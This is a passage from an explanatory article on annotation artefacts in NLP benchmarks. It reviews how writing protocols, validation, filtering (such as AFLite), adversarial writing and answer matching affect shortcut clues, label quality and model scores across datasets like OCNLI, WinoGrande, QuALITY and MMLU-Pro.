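The share of examples with three matching votes, the usual headline figure, hardly changes when the clues do. Asking for three hypotheses instead of one raised agreement slightly, but Hu and colleagues found that it also made the hypotheses more revealing, so they added the bonus and then the limit. A benchmark builder who compared the two versions by agreement alone would have chosen the one with the worse artefact. The validators were also unlikely to find the wording odd, since the researchers had picked them from among the writers.

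Bowman and Dahl cite this work as evidence that small interventions during writing, such as bonuses for avoiding overused words, can significantly improve a dataset without restricting writers much. The counts partly support this, because the limit replaced a common clue with a rarer one. "No" occurred in about 6% of the hypotheses under the first protocol, and the two words for "only" occurred in about 3% under the limit. "Only" was also no more reliable a clue than "no" had been.

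Hu and colleagues also tested a model trained on XNLI's Chinese translation of MultiNLI, so that it could not have learned their writers' habits. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% on the one-per-label items to 70.8% on those written under the limit. They conclude that the new instructions produced harder items, but part of the fall may have another cause. Negation is also linked to contradiction in MultiNLI, so the model could have used "no" as a clue on the one-per-label items and lost that help on the items written under the limit.

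Artefacts were still large in the OCNLI test set, although every item had been validated and came from either the protocol with the bonus or the one with the limit. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 65.0%, compared with 38.1% for always choosing the most common label. A similar test on the English MultiNLI gave 62.0%. The OCNLI score was 64.0% on writers' first hypotheses and 65.5% on their third, so writers did not become less predictable as they ran out of easy ideas.

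These figures do not show how much the bonus and the limit helped, because the hypothesis-only score covers the two protocols together and the other two protocols have no such score. The protocols were also not a controlled experiment, since the researchers wrote later instructions in response to earlier results and took some of the examples in those instructions from hypotheses they had already collected.

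### A randomised trial of four writing protocols

In a controlled experiment, *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four protocols for writing reading comprehension questions. Each worker saw a passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four options. The instructions asked for one correct answer, little word overlap between options and passage, and distractors that would fool a careless reader.

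Workers in the justification protocol did the baseline task and also explained, in one to three sentences, how to find the answer and what made the question hard.

The other two protocols trained and selected the writers. Workers first took a tutorial with two quizzes and a writing test, and the best 60% went on to three small practice rounds. After each round, graders scored each question on whether it was answerable and unambiguous, how closely one would have to read the passage to answer it, how creative it was, and whether its distractors were distracting. Workers received their scores with examples of their best and worst questions, and the top 80% continued. A fifth of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, which produced the data.

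In the expert protocol, three researchers did all the grading. In the crowd protocol, researchers graded the tutorial and the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the workers to grade the other two rounds, with five grades per question.

In the final step, the researchers shuffled the questions from all four protocols into a single validation task, where validators picked an answer or marked the question as invalid. Two validators judged most questions, and the researchers combined their votes with the writer's. Ten validators judged each of a random 500 questions from each protocol. Experts had already answered one in ten items, and seven validators lost access to the task because they got more than half of these wrong. The researchers discarded a question if no answer had a majority or if the majority called it invalid.

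| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written | 1,558 | 1,534 | 1,600 | 1,580 |
| Questions left after validation | 1,492 | 1,437 | 1,544 | 1,500 |
| Share discarded | 4.2% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Cost per question | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |
| Agreement among validators (alpha) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Model sees passage and options | 69.9% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
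| Model sees question and options | 41.9% | 38.3% | 43.9% | 42.8% |
| Model sees options only | 34.9% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 35.7% |

The cost per question is the total pay of writers and crowd graders divided by the number of final questions. Counting the researchers' own time raises the cost of the expert protocol to $4.23 per question, which is still less than that of the crowd protocol. Two validators added about 75 cents per question.

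The clearest result comes from a model that saw the passage and options but not the question. It answered 69.9% of the baseline items and 52.0% of the expert ones correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Since all four sets went through the same validation, the 18-point difference must come from how the items were written. Validation removed about as many questions from the worst set as from the best, and it did not bring the model's accuracy down to a similar low level on all four.

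The length of the answer options partly explains how the model managed without the question. Options averaged 3.7 words in the baseline set and 9.1 in the expert set. Nangia and colleagues observe that the very short answers tended to come straight out of the passage, so a model could often look for the option that the text mentions. The contrast in artefacts between the two sets may be larger than the model's results suggest, because about 15% of the expert questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% of the baseline ones. A model loses nothing by not seeing a generic question, so some of its successes on the expert set involve no artefact.

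Across the four sets, the higher the validators' agreement (alpha), the more the questions gave away about their answers, with the expert questions lowest on both and the baseline questions highest. Four sets are too few to establish a general rule, but a builder who chose a protocol by its agreement score would have chosen the baseline.

None of the protocols removed the clue in the options. A model that saw only the options scored between 33.9% and 35.7% on all four sets. Correct options tended to be longer than distractors in every set, and a rule based on length alone scored between 31.5% and 34.3%, nearly as high as the trained model. Validators had looked at each of these questions, but they were asked for the right answer and had no reason to object when it was also the longest.

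Graders, unlike validators, were asked how much of the passage one would need to read, which bears on artefacts. This is a judgement about a single item, and experts could make it with some consistency. Their alpha over the whole set of grades was 0.65, compared with 0.33 for the promoted workers. In the crowd protocol, question difficulty rose most between the first and second rounds, the only interval between practice rounds in which experts did the grading. The crowd protocol's score on passage and options (57.7%) is no better than that of the justification protocol (57.9%), in which nobody graded anything and about half of a sample of the explanations were copies or near-copies.

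### Keeping only unanimous items

A builder with plenty of votes may want to release only the items that everyone agreed on. The ten-vote questions in the trial show how this affects the scores of two models, RoBERTa and the stronger UnifiedQA.

| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all | 482 | 471 | 472 | 464 |
| Questions, unanimous only | 340 | 307 | 277 | 271 |
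| RoBERTa, all | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 80.6% |
| RoBERTa, unanimous only | 92.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| UnifiedQA, all | 92.5% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| UnifiedQA, unanimous only | 96.2% | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.5% |

Both models did better on the unanimous questions from every protocol. On the baseline set, RoBERTa's accuracy works out to about 75% on the 142 questions that the filter removes, compared with 92.1% on those it keeps.

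Some of this improves the benchmark. Requiring unanimity removes questions with a wrong or arguable gold label, and human accuracy on the baseline set rose from 95.9% to 99.1%. But it also removes sound questions that were hard enough for one validator to get wrong. On the baseline set, the gap between RoBERTa and human accuracy shrank from 8.7 to 7.0 points, so the cleaner set makes it harder to tell a model from a person. On the expert set, the gap grew from 12.2 to 13.9 points. Nangia and colleagues prefer to compare the protocols on the unanimous questions because any remaining difficulty there is unlikely to be due to bad labels.

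The filter is harshest on the better-written questions. It discards 30% of the baseline set and 42% of the expert set.

Selecting for agreement could also strengthen artefacts. Take again the model from Gardner and colleagues, in which writers discard a share r of the less expected combinations of word and label. Suppose validators then agree unanimously on a share a of the items with the expected combination and a share b of the others. Among the items that remain, the word appears with its expected label in this share of cases:

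a / (a + (1 − r) × b)

If r is one half and a and b are equal, expected combinations make up 67% of the items that pass the filter, the same as before it. If validators are unanimous on 75% of the expected combinations and only 60% of the unexpected ones, that share rises to 71%. A true statement containing "not" may well be the kind of item that one reader in five misjudges.

Nobody in the trial measured partial-input scores on the unanimous questions, so the evidence for this effect is indirect. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI training items that an earlier method had classed as "ambiguous" because a model's confidence in the gold label varied a lot during training. These items had far fewer words tied to a label than a random sample of the same size, so the items that are easy for a model have the most artefacts. Whether the same holds for items that are easy for people depends on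 how much the two groups overlap, which this comparison doesn't show.

### Whether validation helps indirectly

Validation may still reduce artefacts in other ways. It exposes careless writers, whom the builder can then exclude, and it removes questions that nobody can answer.

The trial gives some support to the point about careless writers. In the expert protocol, experts graded the writers' work against a rubric, gave them feedback and dismissed the weakest, and the score on passage and options came out 18 points below the baseline. But the experts did this before the final questions were written, whereas the ordinary validation pass came afterwards and could not affect anyone's writing. The trial also can't separate the effect of dismissing weak writers from the effect of training the rest. Excluding careless writers would in any case leave the clues that careful writers produce, as in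 Story Cloze.

OCNLI supports the narrower claim that checkers can enforce a rule about a pattern the benchmark's builder already knows. With a limit on "no", the word was no longer among the strongest clues to the label, but the checkers had no rule about "only".

Deleting bad questions can't have changed the score much in the trial, because so few were deleted. The model that saw passage and options answered about 1,043 of the 1,492 remaining baseline questions correctly. Its score before validation would have been 71.2% if it had also answered all 66 discarded questions correctly, and 66.9% if it had missed them all. So deletion lowered the score by at most 1.3 percentage points or raised it by at most 3.0. These limits don't account for any questions whose answers the validators changed, or for the small effect of training on a slightly different set.

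For SNLI, a similar estimate can include the changed labels. Validators outvoted the writer on 6.8% of pairs and left 2.0% without a gold label. The assumption most favourable to validation is that the hypothesis-only classifier would have matched the writer's label on all of these pairs and none of the corrected labels. Its score before validation would then have been about 74.5%, so validation would have lowered it by 7.5 points, leaving it 33 points above the score from always guessing the most common label.

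None of OCNLI, the Story Cloze work and the randomised trial compares validated with unvalidated items from the same writers, so none directly measures how validation affects artefacts. For SNLI, this comparison would need no new workers, because Bowman and colleagues released the individual votes with the writer's label first. A researcher could score one hypothesis-only model on the same test pairs twice, once against the writers' labels and once against the gold labels.

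## Ways to reduce artefacts, and the re-checking they need

Benchmark builders have tried to reduce artefacts by changing the writing task, the validation task, the selection of items or the format of the question. Most of these changes weakened the clue they targeted, but several also made labels less certain or introduced a new clue. Validation done before the change cannot reveal these problems.

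### Linguists who revise the instructions every week

After OCNLI limited negators, "only" became a clue to contradiction instead, which shows the weakness of a fixed rule. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested rules that changed as the data came in. They divided 121 Mechanical Turk workers into three groups of similar skill, and 99 of them went on to write hypotheses for sentences from *Slate* magazine. In each of five one-week rounds, each group produced about 3,500 items, and four validators checked 500 of them.

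The baseline group got feedback only through validation. In all three groups, writers could lose the work if validators often rejected their labels, and productive writers earned a $5 bonus per round if validators confirmed at least 95% of their labels.

The second group worked with linguists. After each round, five of the researchers trained a hypothesis-only model on the new items, counted which words went with which labels and read samples. They then banned five to seven more words. By the fifth round, a definitely incorrect statement could not contain "any", "never", "no", "nothing", "not", "only", "always" or "all". From the second round on, the form offered an optional challenge worth 5 to 10 cents, such as using none of the premise's nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Validators checked the label and whether the writer had met the challenge. The third group had the same rules and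 could also talk to the linguists in a chat room.

| | Baseline | Linguists | Linguists and chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who took part | 37 | 30 | 32 |
| Labels confirmed in validation | 93.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Agreement among validators (alpha) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Cost per item, with linguists' time at $40 an hour | $0.38 | $0.50 | $0.60 |

A hypothesis-only model scored lower on both linguist groups' items than on the baseline's, and the gap widened over the five rounds (p = 0.049). The average association between single words and labels grew stronger in the baseline and weaker in the linguist groups. Validation did not stop clues from building up in the baseline, even with bonuses for labels that validators confirmed. The linguists did not eliminate the clues, since in every group the model still scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common label.

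A model that saw both sentences scored about 5 points lower on the linguist groups' items than on the baseline's. Parrish and colleagues think noisy labels are an unlikely cause, because they tested the model only on items that had passed validation. But validators agreed less on the linguist groups' items, so some of the gap may come from sentences that readers interpret differently. As in the trial by Nangia and colleagues, the protocol with the highest agreement had the most artefacts.

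The cleaner data did not produce better models. Models trained on the three sets scored about the same on MultiNLI items from other sources and on Adversarial NLI, a dataset written to fool models. Their scores did differ on HANS, a test with sentence pairs that share many words although the first sentence does not entail the second. Training on the linguist groups' items improved HANS scores in the last two rounds, after the researchers had added challenges about shared words, but the gain was statistically reliable only for a model already trained on MultiNLI.

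Banning a word for one label can also create the opposite clue. If "not" may appear in entailed and neutral sentences but not in contradictions, a model can use it to rule out contradiction. One of the challenges encouraged such reversals by paying writers to use a word that was banned for another label. Word associations still fell, which suggests that the reversals did not outweigh the gains, but a builder can only know this by recounting the associations after every change.

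Workers took up only 28.6% of the challenges in the linguist group and 21.2% in the chat group. In an exit survey, more than half of the workers in these groups said they would have done more for higher pay. The chat room had no measurable effect on the data, though it nearly doubled the linguists' hours.

### Starting from existing sentences

Another approach changes what writers start from. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had 19 professional annotators write 8,500 NLI items under each of five protocols. The researchers trained the model RoBERTa on each set, with and without the premises. They also measured transfer, meaning how much prior training on each set helped RoBERTa with the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests.

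| What the writer starts from | Accuracy on whole items | Accuracy on hypotheses alone | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three empty boxes (the baseline) | 84.8% | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Three empty boxes and a whole paragraph as the premise | 78.3% | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| A copy of the premise in each box, to edit | 82.9% | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| A similar sentence in each box, to edit | 82.5% | 45.1% | 70.3 |

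Editing a copy of the premise reduced artefacts most. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell by 17.5 points, to about 7 points above guessing, while accuracy on whole items fell by only 1.9 points. Noisier labels would have lowered both scores, so they cannot explain most of the drop in hypothesis-only accuracy. Editing probably helped because an edited copy keeps many of the premise's words whatever its label. In the baseline, 231 of the 255 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions. In the edited copies, the word most strongly tied to a label was "years", and only 135 of its 239 uses were in neutral sentences.

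In a fifth protocol, the writer composed one sentence that was true of a premise but not of a similar one, and another that was false of the first premise but not of the second. This protocol also weakened the word clues, but it produced only entailments and contradictions.

Training on data from any of the protocols raised RoBERTa's SuperGLUE average above the 67.3 it scored without that data, but none of the four new protocols helped as much as the baseline protocol. Bowman and colleagues conclude that artefacts are a tolerable side effect in training data, and that the new protocols may still be useful for test data. Editing didn't save time, since writers took three to four minutes per premise under every protocol.

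Because the items were for training, the researchers did not run a validation pass. A benchmark built with the editing task would need validation. Changing "promote" to "demote" in a long sentence quickly makes a contradiction, but a small edit can also leave it unclear whether the two sentences conflict.

In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used software instead of writers to create sentence pairs. It paired similar sentences from news articles or Wikipedia, or paired an English Wikipedia sentence with a machine translation of its counterpart in another language. Workers only labelled the pairs. Labelling cost less than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many items.

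The paired news sentences looked clean on the usual test, a hypothesis-only model, which scored 38.8%, compared with 44.3% for always answering "contradiction". On the crowd-written news items, such a model scored 47.8%, compared with 38.1% for always choosing the most common label. But the paired sentences had a stronger clue of another kind, word overlap. In their test set, the two sentences of an entailed pair shared 69% of their distinct words on average, compared with 21% for the other labels. In the crowd-written set, the shares were 23% for entailment and about 14% for the others. A hypothesis-only model can't detect this clue because it sees only one of the two sentences. Feng and colleagues warned about this gap in the test.

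Five votes also failed to produce a majority label more often on the automatically paired test items (12% to 16%) than on the written ones (10% to 13%). Models trained on the paired sets did somewhat worse on average across nine test sets than models trained on crowd-written news items. Vania and colleagues therefore conclude that crowd writing is still the best method known for this kind of data. Their sets had fewer than 7,000 training items each, so the hypothesis-only scores in particular are weak evidence.

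### Validation tasks that look for shortcuts

A validation pass can look for shortcuts if it gives validators something other than the whole item and unlimited time. The builders of QuALITY, the benchmark of long articles, ran two validation tasks on each question:

1. A timed reader sees the question and its four options without the article.
2. The reader presses a button and has 40 seconds to skim the article or search it for keywords.
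3. The article disappears, and the reader has five seconds to choose an answer. Five people do this for each question.
4. Three to five other readers take as long as they like over the whole article, answer the question and report whether it has a single best answer.
5. A question counts as hard if most of the timed readers get it wrong and the untimed readers get it right.

Writers earned a bonus for hard questions, so they had a reason to avoid answers that a keyword search would find. Of the 7,620 questions they wrote, 6,737 passed the untimed check, and 3,360 of these were hard. The whole process cost $9.10 per question.

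The split between easy and hard questions is rough. If all five skimmers guess at random among four options, a majority will still be correct about 10% of the time, and the question will count as easy. The gold labels for the hard questions are also somewhat less certain. New readers with unlimited time matched the gold label on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

The timed task reduced but did not remove the clues in the questions and options. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested without the article scored 43.3% on the whole test set and 38.2% on the hard part, compared with 25% for guessing. Timed readers spend their 40 seconds looking for the answer in the text, so they have little reason to notice patterns in how correct options are worded.

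A builder could test directly whether the options give away the answer by showing them, without the question, to a separate group of validators and asking which looks most likely to be correct. A single result would mean little, so the builder would look at the total. If 1,000 four-option questions each went to one validator, guessing would give about 250 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 14, so a total of 300 would be strong evidence of a clue. Telling validators the right answer after each choice would let them learn the writers' habits, much as a trained model does. The builder would then need to ask successful validators how they chose, since some will have worked out the question from the options.

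### Filtering out predictable items

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) checked for one shortcut during an ordinary validation pass and then filtered the items with an algorithm. The benchmark is modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of expert-written puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." The model has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Each sentence has a twin in which one changed word reverses the answer, here "small" instead of "large". The twins also help prevent artefacts, because most words occur equally often with both answers.

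Crowd workers wrote about 77,000 such questions. Three validators judged each one, and a question was kept only if most of them answered it correctly, they found one option clearly more plausible, and nobody could answer it from the words around the pronoun alone. A question ending "because it was going so fast" would fail the last test if the options were a race car and a school bus. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

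These questions still had a pattern that the validators' rule did not cover. In one, a monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can choose the balls just by matching a positive verb with a positive adjective. To find such patterns without naming them in advance, Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
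2. Use this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the right option from the embeddings, each on a different random 10,000 questions.
4. Have each classifier predict the answers to the questions it did not train on. A question's score is the share of these predictions that are right.
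5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, leaving any that score below 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

The filtering left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the original set. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured its effect by comparing the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 2.53 to 0.12. Removing questions at random left it at 2.51, and filtering by single-word clues left it at 2.42, so most of the pattern was not in single words.

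On the filtered test set, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. When the models saw only the text around the blank, they scored between 50.0% and 51.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The before-and-after comparison covers only the embeddings, so it doesn't show how much the filter lowered any model's accuracy.

The removed questions may have been useful for training, not merely easy to exploit. RoBERTa did no better than chance on the test when it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions. It scored 74.7% when it trained on 10,234 questions from the full training set, most of which the filter had rejected. The model evidently learned something from the rejected questions that helped on the filtered ones, perhaps real knowledge about how sentences work or a pattern that had survived the filter.

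The main objection to filtering is that it keeps questions that are hard for one model, whatever the reason. If a question's gold label is wrong, classifiers that have learned the usual pattern will mostly get it wrong, so it gets a low score and stays. Suppose 2% of the questions are mislabelled, and the filter keeps 80% of those but only 26% of the sound ones. The mislabelled share then rises from 2% to 5.9%. Guo found a similar concentration in ImageNet-Hard. For WinoGrande, the human score limits the problem somewhat, since the majority of three new workers disagreed with the gold label on only 6% of the filtered test questions, and some of those disagreements will have been the workers' mistakes.

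Filtering also damaged the twin design, because the algorithm often removed one twin and kept the other, leaving a sentence with no partner to balance its words. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. The 2022 paper also says that many of the filtered sentences do not meet the original requirements for such puzzles. The difficulty did not last either. A system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% by then, in the paper's view without much progress in common-sense reasoning.

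Training data allows a gentler approach, which is to keep every item but change how much it counts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, first estimated P(y|h), the probability of an item's label given its hypothesis alone. They then gave the item this weight:

w = 1 / ((1 − ε) × P(y|h) + ε)

The small constant ε stops the weight from becoming huge when the probability is close to zero. With ε = 0.01, an item whose label has a probability of 0.9 given the hypothesis gets a weight of 1.1, and an item whose label has a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 9.2.

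With this setting on SNLI, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.4% on the hard part of the test set but fell from 87.0% to 78.9% on the whole set. Results on two datasets made by other methods improved by less than a point. A model trained on reweighted MultiNLI data gained much more on one of them, JOCI, rising from 41.2% to 48.6%. The method has the same weakness as filtering, because a contradiction mislabelled as an entailment is likely to get a large weight. It also leaves the benchmark unchanged, so other models can still use the clues.

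### Writing against a model

A builder can ask writers for items that a model gets wrong, instead of removing easy items afterwards. Adversarial NLI, published in 2020, uses the MultiNLI writing task with an added incentive to fool a model. Human verifiers then check the items that fool the model.

Verification is much more important when writers are trying to fool a model than in an ordinary benchmark. Suppose writers mislabel 7% of their items, about the share on which SNLI's validators outvoted the writer. Suppose also that the model disagrees with the writer's label on 10% of the correctly labelled items and 90% of the mislabelled ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model would seem to fail on 93 correctly labelled items and 63 mislabelled ones, so about 40% of its apparent failures would be the writers' mistakes.

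| | Model wrong on 10% of sound items | Model wrong on 3% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items that fool the model | 93 | 28 |
| Mislabelled items that seem to fool it | 63 | 63 |
| Mislabelled share before verification | 40% | 69% |
| Mislabelled share if verifiers catch 85% of them | 9% | 25% |

If the verifiers stay the same, a benchmark built with a stronger model will have writers' mistakes in a much larger share of its items. The builder then has to spend more on verification, or the benchmark will largely test whether other models make the same mistakes.

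Writing items that fool a model does not remove artefacts either. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, RoBERTa trained on the full Adversarial NLI training set, which includes SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 53.2% on the Adversarial NLI validation items without the premises and 61.5% with them. With only 8,500 training items, the model without premises scored 34.3%, but this is not good evidence that the data had few artefacts, because the model with premises scored only 35.7% and neither had learned much. The 61.5% may be low because the items were written to defeat RoBERTa in particular.

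Pang and colleagues decided against using this method for QuALITY. Models did so badly on long articles that writers would have learned little from their failures, and a test designed to defeat one model might be less useful for comparing others. The time limit gave writers a goal they could reason about, since they had to imagine what another person could find in 40 seconds.

### Free answers instead of options

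Some artefacts exist only because a benchmark shows wrong answers alongside the right one. Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and using what they call answer matching. The tested model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model then checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer.

The study first tested the matching model's reliability on difficult questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose free-form answers software can check exactly. It measured how well several evaluation methods agreed with that exact check using Scott's pi, an agreement measure similar to kappa. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for questions they could not answer without seeing the options. The much larger DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 when it judged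 answers without a reference and 0.98 when it had one.

Matching also agreed closely with human graders on written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the ranking of models changed on both benchmarks. The method cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

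A valid multiple-choice question is often not a valid open question. "Which of these is a mammal?" has one correct answer when the options are a trout, a bat and a wren, but thousands without options. Two annotators therefore judged whether each question was specific enough without its options and had a single answer. Filtering on these judgements removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. The original validators could not have made these judgements because they saw the options.

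Answer matching does not remove clues in the questions or in the distribution of answers. A model that always wrote "2" would still get more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions right. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague answers or answers that list several possibilities. They recommend other methods for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as translation.

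### What repaired benchmarks gained and lost

MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by using a language model to write more distractors, which raised the number of options from four to ten. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that Chizhov and colleagues selected to reduce the faults they had found in it. Balepur and colleagues ran their automatic rubric on both benchmarks and the originals. The table gives the share of items with each fault, except in the last two rows. A dash marks a change that Balepur and colleagues do not discuss.

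| | HellaSwag | GoldenSwag | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distractor that is also correct | 18% | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Implausible distractors | – | – | 7% | 17% |
| Options of clearly different length | 52% | 43% | – | – |
| Grammatical mismatch between question and options | 68% | 79% | – | – |
| Shortcut in the options | 31% | 34% | 12% | 12% |
| Average share of the 19 writing rules broken | 42% | 44% | 12% | 15% |
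| Average accuracy of ten models | 78% | 84% | 79% | 63% |

GoldenSwag has far fewer items with several correct answers, as its builders intended. They also wanted to improve the grammar, but the share of items with grammatical mismatches rose. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the automated filtering may have caused this.

Some of MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty is probably spurious. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change". A model that knows the answer has to guess which wording is marked correct. If models lose half the points they would otherwise get on the additional 12% of items with a correct distractor, this accounts for up to 6 of the 16 points by which accuracy fell.

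These shares are uncertain because they come from language-model judges, and even the best of these agreed with people on only about four in five rubric judgements of benchmark questions. The 18% for HellaSwag, for instance, is more than twice what Chizhov and colleagues found with a different model and prompt. Comparing two versions of a benchmark is more reliable than either share alone if the judge makes the same mistakes on both, but the judge might treat model-written distractors differently from human-written ones.

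The options-only test also has to be repeated after items are filtered. When Chizhov and colleagues prompted a model without the text to complete, the options revealed less about the correct answer in GoldenSwag than in HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Selecting items that a prompted model could not guess had left, or even strengthened, a pattern that a trained model could learn.

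Language models can also introduce new faults when they correct questions. Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, along with the faults found using the rubric, and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with at least two faults fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

A builder who repairs a benchmark can detect damage on this scale without validating every question again. If new validators answered 200 random questions from each version and reported every option they thought was correct, a rise from 10% to 22% would be about 3.3 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The validators should not know which version a question comes from or which option is official. The builder also needs to train a new partial-input model on the repaired items, since a model trained on the old ones has learned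 only the old clues.
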